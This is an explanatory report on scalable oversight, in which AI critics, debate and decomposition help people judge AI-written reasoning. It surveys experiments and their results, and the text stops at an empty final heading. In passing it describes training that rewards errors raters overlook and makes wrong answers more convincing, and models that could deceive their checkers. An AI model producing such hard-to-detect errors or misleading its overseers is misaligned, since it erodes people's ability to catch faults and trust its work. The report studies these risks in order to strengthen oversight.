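# How People and AI Systems Check AI Reasoning Together

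## What joint checking is and why people need help

In joint checking, one AI system helps a person judge another AI system's answer and the reasoning behind it. It matters because AI systems now write long technical work, such as proofs, program code and contracts, that the people responsible for it often cannot assess on their own.

Suppose an engineer asks a language model whether two backup pumps satisfy a safety rule requiring a probability of 95 percent or more that at least one pump works. The model returns a two-page solution in twelve numbered steps and concludes that they do. Step 7 multiplies the two pumps' 10 percent chances of failure to get a 1 percent chance that both fail. That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. The engineer's question mentioned that both pumps draw on the same power supply, so their failures are not independent. The engineer has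 ten minutes to accept or reject the solution.

The engineer is the judge, and the decision to accept or reject is the verdict. If a second AI system reads the two pages and draws attention to step 7, that system is an assistant, but the judge still decides the verdict. An engineer who checks the pages without an assistant is doing unaided checking, which is the baseline for any claim that help is worth having. The judge is normally a person, but some experiments use a weaker AI model instead, called a stand-in judge.

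The ground truth is whether the solution is right, regardless of what the judge decides. The engineer doesn't know it, which is why the solution needs checking. Researchers who study checking need it to score verdicts, so they choose problems with established answers, but even those answers can be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard test questions for AI, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

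### Right answers and sound reasoning

The engineer may want to know whether "yes" is the right answer, or whether the twelve steps give good grounds for it. A solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Suppose the power supply at one plant fails 2 percent of the time, that this is already included in each pump's 10 percent failure rate, and that the pumps otherwise fail independently. Both pumps then fail about 2.7 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. At least one works about 97.3 percent of the time, so "yes" is right although step 7 is wrong. At a second, otherwise identical plant where the supply fails 6 percent of the time, both pumps fail about 6.2 percent of the time, and the same two-page solution gives a wrong answer. Someone who checked only the conclusion at the first plant would have accepted the solution, and might well have reused the method at the second.

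Mathematics has clearer examples. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asks for the sum of two numbers. One solution finds 9 and 20, another finds 7 and 22, and both report 29. The "miracle steps" in the title are stranger. One solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

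Such cases are common enough to matter. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and labelled each one separately for the final answer and for the first false step. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine error in the reasoning. Establishing the ground truth was also much harder for the reasoning than for the final answer. The team had one set of labels from physicists and another from a structured exchange between AI models. The two sets agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6 percent of the solutions that both covered. Where both marked a faulty step, they marked the same one only about half the time.

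Checking is difficult partly because "faulty" has no single meaning. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as an error if it commits to a false claim, but not merely because it makes a plausible claim without proof. Under the stricter auditing instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a skipped step or an unsupported claim is also a flaw. A solution can pass one standard and fail the other, so whoever sets up a check has to tell the judge which one applies.

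Even when people mainly want the answer, the reasoning behind it matters whenever someone will use the method again. It also matters when nobody can confirm the answer by other means, since the reasoning is then most of the evidence the judge has.

### What the verdicts are for

A verdict may only decide whether one engineer uses one solution. But AI developers collect verdicts in large numbers, and for them the most consequential use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to predict how a person would rate a new output. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of mistake, the training rewards that mistake.

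Verdicts are also used to score models. An evaluator has judges assess a few hundred answers from each of two models and compares the share of each model's answers that they accept. Careless mistakes add noise to this comparison, which judging more answers can reduce. A bias that the judges share, such as a preference for long and confident answers, is worse because it favours one model no matter how many answers they read.

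The remaining use is the audit, in which someone reviews work already done, such as a sample of an AI agent's code or the log of its actions. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on help for human raters at Google DeepMind, use the terms training, evaluation and monitoring, and their "monitoring" also covers work still under way. If an auditor misses a fault, it stays in place and other people build on it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a flaw in AI-written research can end up inside the next model, which may then have to be trained again.

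### Why a person alone is not enough

Sometimes the judge doesn't know enough to evaluate the AI's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rating a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. An expert may find the move strange without knowing whether it is bad. Expertise can also mislead, because experts have learned to look for the mistakes that people make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file named "scheming_test.py". The name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it.

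More often, the judge has the knowledge but not enough time. Any competent engineer would find the fault in step 7 in an afternoon, but a judge with ten minutes has eleven other steps to read and no sign of which one is wrong. The problem is worse for longer work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) mentions the difficulty of spotting every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay.

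People also need help because AI produces so much work to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't directly measure how well anyone reviewed the code. But they make plausible Bodkin and colleagues' argument that AI will produce more than people can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. Reviewers also miss more when they are under pressure to get through a lot of work quickly.

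The last difficulty comes from training. If raters catch nine in ten errors of one kind and one in ten of another, training on their ratings penalises the first kind heavily and the second hardly at all. After enough training, most of the remaining errors are of the kind that raters overlook. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. OpenAI warned of this problem in 2022, and some experimental evidence now shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues count the problem among their main reasons to expect that errors in AI-written research will be harder to spot than errors in human research. More reviewers would ease the shortage of time, at a price, but would do little about errors that reviewers as a group tend to miss.

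Researchers call the problem of supervising AI under these conditions scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote two uses of the term. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making limited human oversight effective when training AI, which is mostly a problem of time and volume. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where the shortage is of expertise. Google DeepMind calls the field amplified oversight, and Bridgers and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent. Shah and colleagues set the target that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. That is an ideal, and it is hard to see how anyone could test directly whether an arrangement meets it.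 Joint checking is the part of this field in which a person helps reach the verdict.

### The hope that checking is easier than finding

People who design joint checking hope that judging a flaw someone has pointed out should be much easier than finding it. The engineer might need an hour to find the error in the two pages, but only a minute to judge it once an assistant notes that step 7 assumes independence and that the pumps share a power supply. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what their client wants, but if a second AI picks out a few faulty lines, a person can judge those lines quickly.

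In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the broader claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, with examples from sport, consumer goods and science. He estimated that a paper for a leading machine-learning conference takes over a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate review committees mostly agree on which papers to accept. (Their agreement doesn't prove them right, since two committees can miss the same fault.) Leike also listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it may take less work than finding a flaw hidden in it. He also conceded that material designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

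The narrower claim, about flaws that have been pointed out, is easier to defend. In the discussion under the online essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one commenter grants that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but argues that a correct claim to have found one is quite easy to verify, and that this is what matters if AI systems help with the checking. Another replies that people want to know that the program has no holes at all. An AI that names a problem, waits for the repair and then names the next one never gives them that assurance. Saghir (2026) explains in *The verification asymmetry* that a single example proves that a bug exists, while the claim that no bugs remain covers every possible case. This seems to be the most serious limit on the hope that AI can help people check. If the assistant reports nothing wrong with the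 pump solution, the engineer learns little unless she also knows how often it overlooks such errors.

The hope is also weak where people cannot settle a dispute even after they see it. Whether two pumps share a power supply is a matter of fact, but experts disagree about whether an experiment on a small AI model reveals anything about a large one. A judge who learns that the argument depends on the experiment may be no closer to a verdict. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it lacks clear criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They add that some failures are not found in any single part of the work. Ten studies can each be correct within their stated uncertainty and still all depend on one doubtful assumption, so a reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

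The assistant's objection to a step can also be mistaken, so the judge has to check both the step and the objection. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to err together, which suggests that an assistant built from the same model as the solver could miss the step that the solver got wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more general "dependency trap", in which people want AI to help in areas where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but need human judgement in those same areas to know that the AI is reliable.

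The forms of help differ in what the judge has to do. With a written critique, the engineer reads an objection to the solution, here that step 7 assumes independence, and decides whether it holds. In a debate, one AI defends the "yes", another attacks it, and the engineer picks the winner. Decomposition breaks the two pages into smaller questions that the engineer can answer separately, such as whether the pumps have any part in common. An assistant can also show evidence without arguing for a conclusion, for instance by placing the sentence about the power supply next to step 7. Routing means deciding beforehand whether the engineer or an AI rater should judge a particular solution.

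## Setting the baseline: what counts as an improvement

A test of joint checking needs four sets of answers to the same questions: answers from judges alone, from the AI alone, and from judges with the AI's help, plus trusted reference answers used to score the other three.

If helped judges beat unaided ones, the help has made people better at the task. This is a fairly weak result, because a person who knows less than the AI can improve just by copying it. Someone who gets 60 percent of the questions right alone, and then repeats the answers of an AI that gets 80 percent right, gains 20 points without checking anything. Comparing helped judges with the AI alone shows whether the person contributes anything. If the helped judges score lower, anyone relying on them would get more right answers by accepting everything the AI produces. Comparing the judges' answers with the reference answers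 shows how many errors are left. An arrangement can beat both baselines and still let through more errors than a plant operator could tolerate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is also commonly called complementarity. The paper points out that augmentation may be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to an AI. A person can also be worth including despite lowering average accuracy, if she prevents rare but serious errors.

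Both baselines, the person alone and the AI alone, have to be fair. People judging without AI help need the same time and tools, such as web search, as people judging with it. When one AI writes the solution and a second helps to check it, "the AI alone" could mean accepting every solution or letting the second AI give the verdict. If a person with AI help is no more accurate than the better of those two methods, the comparison hasn't shown that the person is needed.

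### What the total hides

An invented example shows why the total number of right answers isn't enough. In it, the AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions like the one about the pumps and gets 700 right. The table splits the judge's right answers by whether the AI was right.

| | Right where the AI is right (700) | Right where the AI is wrong (300) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 700 | 0 | 700 |
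| Person alone | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Person with help | 630 | 60 | 690 |

Help raises the judge's total from 680 to 690 correct answers. Her accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, she reaches the right answer 60 times instead of 120, so her correction rate falls from 40 to 20 percent. This is over-reliance. She has become readier to accept whatever the AI says, and her total improves because the AI is usually right. Her total is also still 10 below the AI's.

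The correction rate would also be misleading on its own, because a judge who rejected every answer would score 100 percent. Some 2026 studies report the correction rate directly, which makes them useful for deciding which cases a person should judge.

The judge beats the AI only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Here she corrects 60 and spoils 70. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right 700 times out of 1,000 and she corrects 20 percent of its wrong answers, she must spoil fewer than about one right answer in twelve. If the AI is right 950 times, the same correction rate yields only 10 corrections, and she must spoil fewer than about one right answer in a hundred.

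Two more counts describe how much the judge and the AI could gain from each other. The opportunity is the number of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, which is 120 for the unaided judge. The risk is the number that she gets wrong and the AI gets right, which is 140. Now imagine a referee who always knows which of them to believe. The referee is right whenever at least one of them is, and that total is the ceiling for any method of choosing between their answers. Adding the opportunity to the AI's total gives the ceiling, and so does adding the risk to the person's:

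ceiling = 700 + 120 = 680 + 140 = 820

The ceiling's gain over the better source is therefore always the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 120 here. If a person and an AI make exactly the same mistakes, choosing between them gains nothing, however good they both are.

Once the judge uses the AI's help, her opportunity is 60 and her risk is 70, so the ceiling drops to 760. The number of questions on which she and the AI agree on a wrong answer rises from 180 to 240. A supervisor who looks into every disagreement between them will never look at those. (The ceiling applies only to choosing between two given answers. A judge and an AI that reason together could in principle solve some of the 180 questions that each would miss alone.)

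### Sandwiching

All these counts depend on reference answers, and scalable oversight is about work for which nobody has reliable ones. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to study the problem anyway. Researchers pick a task at which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which is why the method is called "sandwiching". The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts or from anything the experts have already written. The experts score the result only at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI better than any expert, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

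The proposal was untested when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could talk to the AI but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The AI was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current models. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a public test set covering many school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the assistant to find things in the text.

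Ten people took part, five on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. In each group, one person did far better than the other four without the assistant, scoring 84 percent against 57 on the exam questions and 89 against 49 on the stories. The team left both people out of the results because the method requires people who lack something the AI can supply.

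| Percentage of answers right | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with AI | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with AI, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method had the AI write out its reasoning twenty times and answer from the version that a reward model scored highest. Participants with AI help beat even this stronger baseline by about ten points on both tasks, but still scored well below the expert estimates.

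The participants' notes describe sensible checking. They learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether it would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the text. Even so, they sometimes believed false claims that the assistant stated confidently. When the combined vote on an exam question reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, it was right 81 percent of the time.

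Bowman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, with only four people per task. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked. Nobody supervising an AI beyond expert level would have that feedback.

### What the helped participants were doing

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts of this experiment and of a repeat that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. They found that longer conversations went with worse answers on the exam questions, although the notes suggest that people did well because they cross-examined the AI. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The gap was wider in the repeat, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

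Recchia's team suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. The evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and mistakes, so the two could be correlated even if questioning the AI helped. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters because this strategy can beat both baselines without anyone checking the AI's reasoning.

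Suppose a judge knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions, and the AI gets 70 percent right both on those and on the other 600. She answers her 400 herself and accepts the AI's answers on the rest, of which 420 are right. She scores 820 to the AI's 700 without finding a single flaw in its answers or reasoning. If a newer AI gets all 400 of those questions right and does no better on the others, it scores 820 by itself. The judge then adds nothing, because the 180 remaining errors are all on questions where she accepts the AI's answer. This way of beating the AI disappears as models become able to answer most of the questions their judges can.

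Conversations about the stories took about 4.5 messages whether the answer was right or wrong. Memory couldn't have helped, because nobody knew the stories in advance or had time to read them. The QuALITY result therefore seems to be better evidence that people can check an AI's claims, at least when they can look up a quotation in seconds.

### Two experiments on unfamiliar questions

The same team then tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answers to, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In both experiments, the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time.

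In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They made a guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not use the web. Half first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers, a one-turn form of debate. First guesses were right 55 percent of the time and final answers 71 percent, a large improvement, but accepting the AI's answer every time would have been better. Participants who read both arguments reached 73 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the AI alone. The others reached 69 percent, clearly below the AI alone.

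Each participant had exactly one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and participants got 72 of these 192 cases right, a correction rate of about 38 percent. But they also got roughly 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the AI had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant did something closer to real checking, either getting the AI to contradict itself or piecing the answer together from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving. Reading arguments for both sides did raise accuracy in the cases where the AI was wrong, but the team hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

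The second experiment gave people much better conditions for checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using any other AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

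The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73 percent right and people who didn't got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with lists did significantly worse in the first wave of participants, but that difference disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and paid people a bonus for each right answer. The lists may have failed to help partly because they were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

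More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after spending 20 minutes trying to verify it, even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One person, who had grown more confident in a wrong answer, had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Participants did show some discernment, since they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

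The team also had ten people do the same research without an AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the groups that saw GPT-4's answer. The two best scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people outside the randomised comparison can't establish much, but their average shows how much GPT-4's apparent benefit depends on what "unaided" means. In the first experiment, people answered questions from the same four fields by guessing from what they already knew, and scored 55 percent. GPT-4's help would look impressive compared with those guesses, but it seems to have added nothing compared with what people could do with a search engine and 20 minutes.

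These experiments used simple kinds of help, two-option questions, non-expert judges and models from 2023, and *Confirmation bias* cautions that they show little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. Their most useful contribution is probably the baseline. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50 percent. Recchia's team instead let the AI give the answer it favoured, and always deferring then scored 75 percent. They knew of no published test in which any oversight procedure had helped human judges more than seeing a frontier model's preferred answer and its reasons.

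### When the combination beats the better partner

The experiments disagree about whether people with AI help beat the AI alone, but reviews of many experiments give some idea of when they do. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured how well the person and the AI performed alone and together. To compare results on different scales, they express each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. On average, the combination beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

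That second average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. One pair of experiments shows both results with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73 percent). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they improved but would have done better to defer to it. In identifying birds, people got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI.

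In over 95 percent of the systems reviewed, the person had the final say after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI on it. That would be a problem for scalable oversight, which mostly concerns tasks at which the AI is stronger. But the pattern has exceptions. In the experiments by Bowman's team, the AI was at least as accurate as the participants on both tasks, and the combination still did better than either alone. A judge needs some way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. She may be able to tell because she is better at the task overall, or because she has the story and can look up a quotation in it.

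Results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. Giving a verdict on a solution is a task of this kind. The combination did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But results varied so widely between experiments that these averages are little help in predicting how a particular arrangement will perform.

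Much of that evidence comes from older AI systems that could classify things but not discuss them. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found much the same in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger review of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a proper study of the method's reliability. The results agree with those of their 2024 review, which covered almost entirely different experiments, and this is some reassurance that the agents got the broad result right.

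In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no detectable difference to performance, but in the 2026 review, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. Explanations could also increase the gain over working alone just by making people more willing to accept an AI that is usually right, as in the invented example. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple explanations led people to trust the AI too much and made the person and AI together less accurate.

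## Giving the person a written critique

A written critique is a list of objections to an answer. An AI model, the critic, reads the question and the answer, describes each flaw it finds, and points to the passage where it occurs. The judge checks the objections one by one and then gives a verdict on the whole answer.

A critic might make three comments on the pump solution. The first correctly points out that step 7 falsely assumes independence. The second is that step 4 rounds a number too early, which is true but doesn't change the conclusion. The third is that step 9 uses the wrong formula, but the formula is right. The engineer benefits only if she acts on the first comment, ignores the second and recognises that the third is wrong.

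### Training a critic and scoring its errors

The most direct way to make a critic is to train a model to imitate human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write critiques of AI answers and trained language models at OpenAI to produce similar ones. The models also learned to estimate whether an answer has any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. These estimates are needed because a model trained this way writes a critique whenever asked, even if the answer is perfect, so the existence of a critique is not evidence of a flaw.

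In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that reviewed short pieces of code. Contractors rated its critiques. This brings back the problem that critics are supposed to solve, because a contractor who can't find the bug in a program can't tell that a critique has missed it.

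The team solved this by planting bugs in code written by ChatGPT. A contractor would add a subtle bug, then describe it as if he had caught it in review. To make sure the bug wasn't too easy to find, he also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Raters then knew at least one bug that a good critique of that code had to mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, which the team suspects is because raters agreed less about which critiques were better.

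To score the finished critic, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks (complaints too trivial to raise). A single overall rating would not distinguish a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim from one that makes two correct but minor points.

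These scores pull against each other, because a longer list is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust the balance after training. For each program, they searched over 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for each of those passages. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also raise more false alarms. The team didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

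### More flaws found, but better verdicts?

To test their critic, Saunders and colleagues had people read a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and list everything wrong with the summary. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by its estimate of their helpfulness.

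People who saw the critiques listed about 50 percent more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more of the serious ones. A longer list could mean that they accepted whatever the model suggested, so the team included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Participants found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The writers also judged the participants' other objections and accepted 71 percent of those made with critiques and 73 percent of those made without, so the critiques don't seem to have led people to pad their lists with false complaints.

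It is less clear that the critiques made people's verdicts more accurate. With critiques, participants found fault with 78 percent of the model-written summaries instead of 54 percent, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But nobody had a trusted rating to show that 4.9 was more accurate. When the paper came out, a former colleague of the team wrote that the clearest test would measure whether critiques helped people judge summaries faster and come closer to the judgements of careful readers of the full text. He said the team had tried this, but the effects were too small to measure clearly without a huge amount of human work. In the published experiment, people took slightly longer with critiques because they had more flaws to write down.

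The task may have left too little room for improvement, because people could judge a summary unaided in about ten minutes. But the approach also assumes that a critique is easier to judge than an answer, and the evidence against that is harder to dismiss. When people compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they compared answers.

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model can describe the flaws in answers it recognises as poor. They had the model write two answers to each question and compared three ways of picking one. Picking at random measures how well the model generates answers. Picking the answer the model rates as less likely to be flawed measures how well it recognises flaws. The third method measures how well the model describes flaws. It wrote a critique of each answer, a person assessed how valid and severe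 the critiques were, and the answer with the less damaging critique was picked.

On summaries, both informed methods beat the random pick, but the model's own recognition of flaws beat its critiques, and the gap did not close with larger models. The paper takes this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't express. It also raises a more mundane explanation, that a model can learn which writing styles tend to go with flawed answers without knowing what the flaw is. The result also depends on the task. Critiques did better than recognition on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Where recognition does better, an assistant could still tell the judge that it suspects a flaw without saying what it is, but the judge would have nothing to check.

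### People, the critic and the two together

The people in the CriticGPT experiments were contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT, with a median of five years' Python experience. They spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it and consult manuals. Some wrote critiques from scratch, while others started from CriticGPT's critique, which they could edit. Those who started from CriticGPT's critique removed its comments more often than they added their own.

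CriticGPT alone caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT, but more than contractors alone. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT alone could not match the teams' completeness at any length setting without raising more false or trivial objections. Whether that amounts to complementarity depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

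These measures concern the critiques that people wrote, and the experiment didn't test whether the critiques led to more accurate verdicts or better-trained models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but acknowledged that critics could also add consistent biases of their own. (Training a critic to win against an author raises further problems.)

The researchers came closer to testing verdicts when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable,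 because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and reading a critique may itself have made people harsher.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of a critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this first with people in every role. Each critic read two other people's answers to a multiple-choice question, compared their reasoning and wrote a critique that chose an answer. Someone else then read the two answers and two such critiques, and wrote a critique of the critiques that also chose an answer. The 32 participants worked on five sets of 64 questions, covering reading, mathematics and reasoning.

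Accuracy rose at each level in all five sets. In mathematics, people got 66 percent right when answering directly, 83 percent when critiquing answers, and 91 percent when critiquing critiques. But a critique of critiques uses the work of five people, so the fair comparison is a vote that takes the same total effort. The advantage over the better of two such votes, one among five direct answers and one among critiques, ranged from nothing in Chinese reading to four points in mathematics. A single question is worth 1.6 points. People worked faster at the higher levels in four of the five sets, though this could be because they saw other people's conclusions and adopted them.

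Wen and colleagues then had AI models write the answers and critiques for questions that most participants could not answer. They used the 7-billion and 72-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

| Percentage of people's answers right | No help | AI answers | AI answers and critiques | AI answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
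| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People gained most from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three rows and lowered it in one, while adding critiques of critiques raised it in one and lowered it in three. Accuracy didn't rise at every step in any row. These results only weakly support the idea that each further level is easier to judge, and many of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

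The experiment suggests that people contributed something, because in ten of the twelve comparisons they were more accurate than the AI output they had just read. But Wen and colleagues had removed the questions that a model always got wrong, where extra levels of critique are least likely to help. In a separate experiment without people, they gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model two wrong answers to critique. It reached the right answer about 1 percent of the time, and further levels of critique barely changed that.

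### Naming the right flaw

A critic can reject a faulty solution for a bad reason. At the plant where the pumps miss the standard, a critic that rejects the pump solution because of the formula in step 9 reaches the right verdict by luck, but its critique is useless because that formula is sound. Scoring only the verdict would count this as a success.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. Experts have checked which are correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error is or what it consists of. Researchers can therefore score separately whether a critic gives the right verdict and whether it identifies the error the experts recorded.

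On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini (all models from 2024 and 2025) at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69 percent of the flawed science solutions. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 a correct solution to compare with the flawed one, it named 79 percent, so models overlook some errors that they can recognise when given the right information. On medical questions, the best model named 80 percent of the errors and a single clinician named 34 percent. This makes the model a promising critic, but it doesn't show how well the clinician could judge the model's objections.

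The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program works, but for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of them, and the human experts scored 26 percent. At the plant where "yes" is correct, the pump solution also reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, because step 7 is wrong. The experts' low score suggests that they often disagreed about what the fault was, so the labels may account for part of the difficulty. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

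### AI code reviewers since 2025

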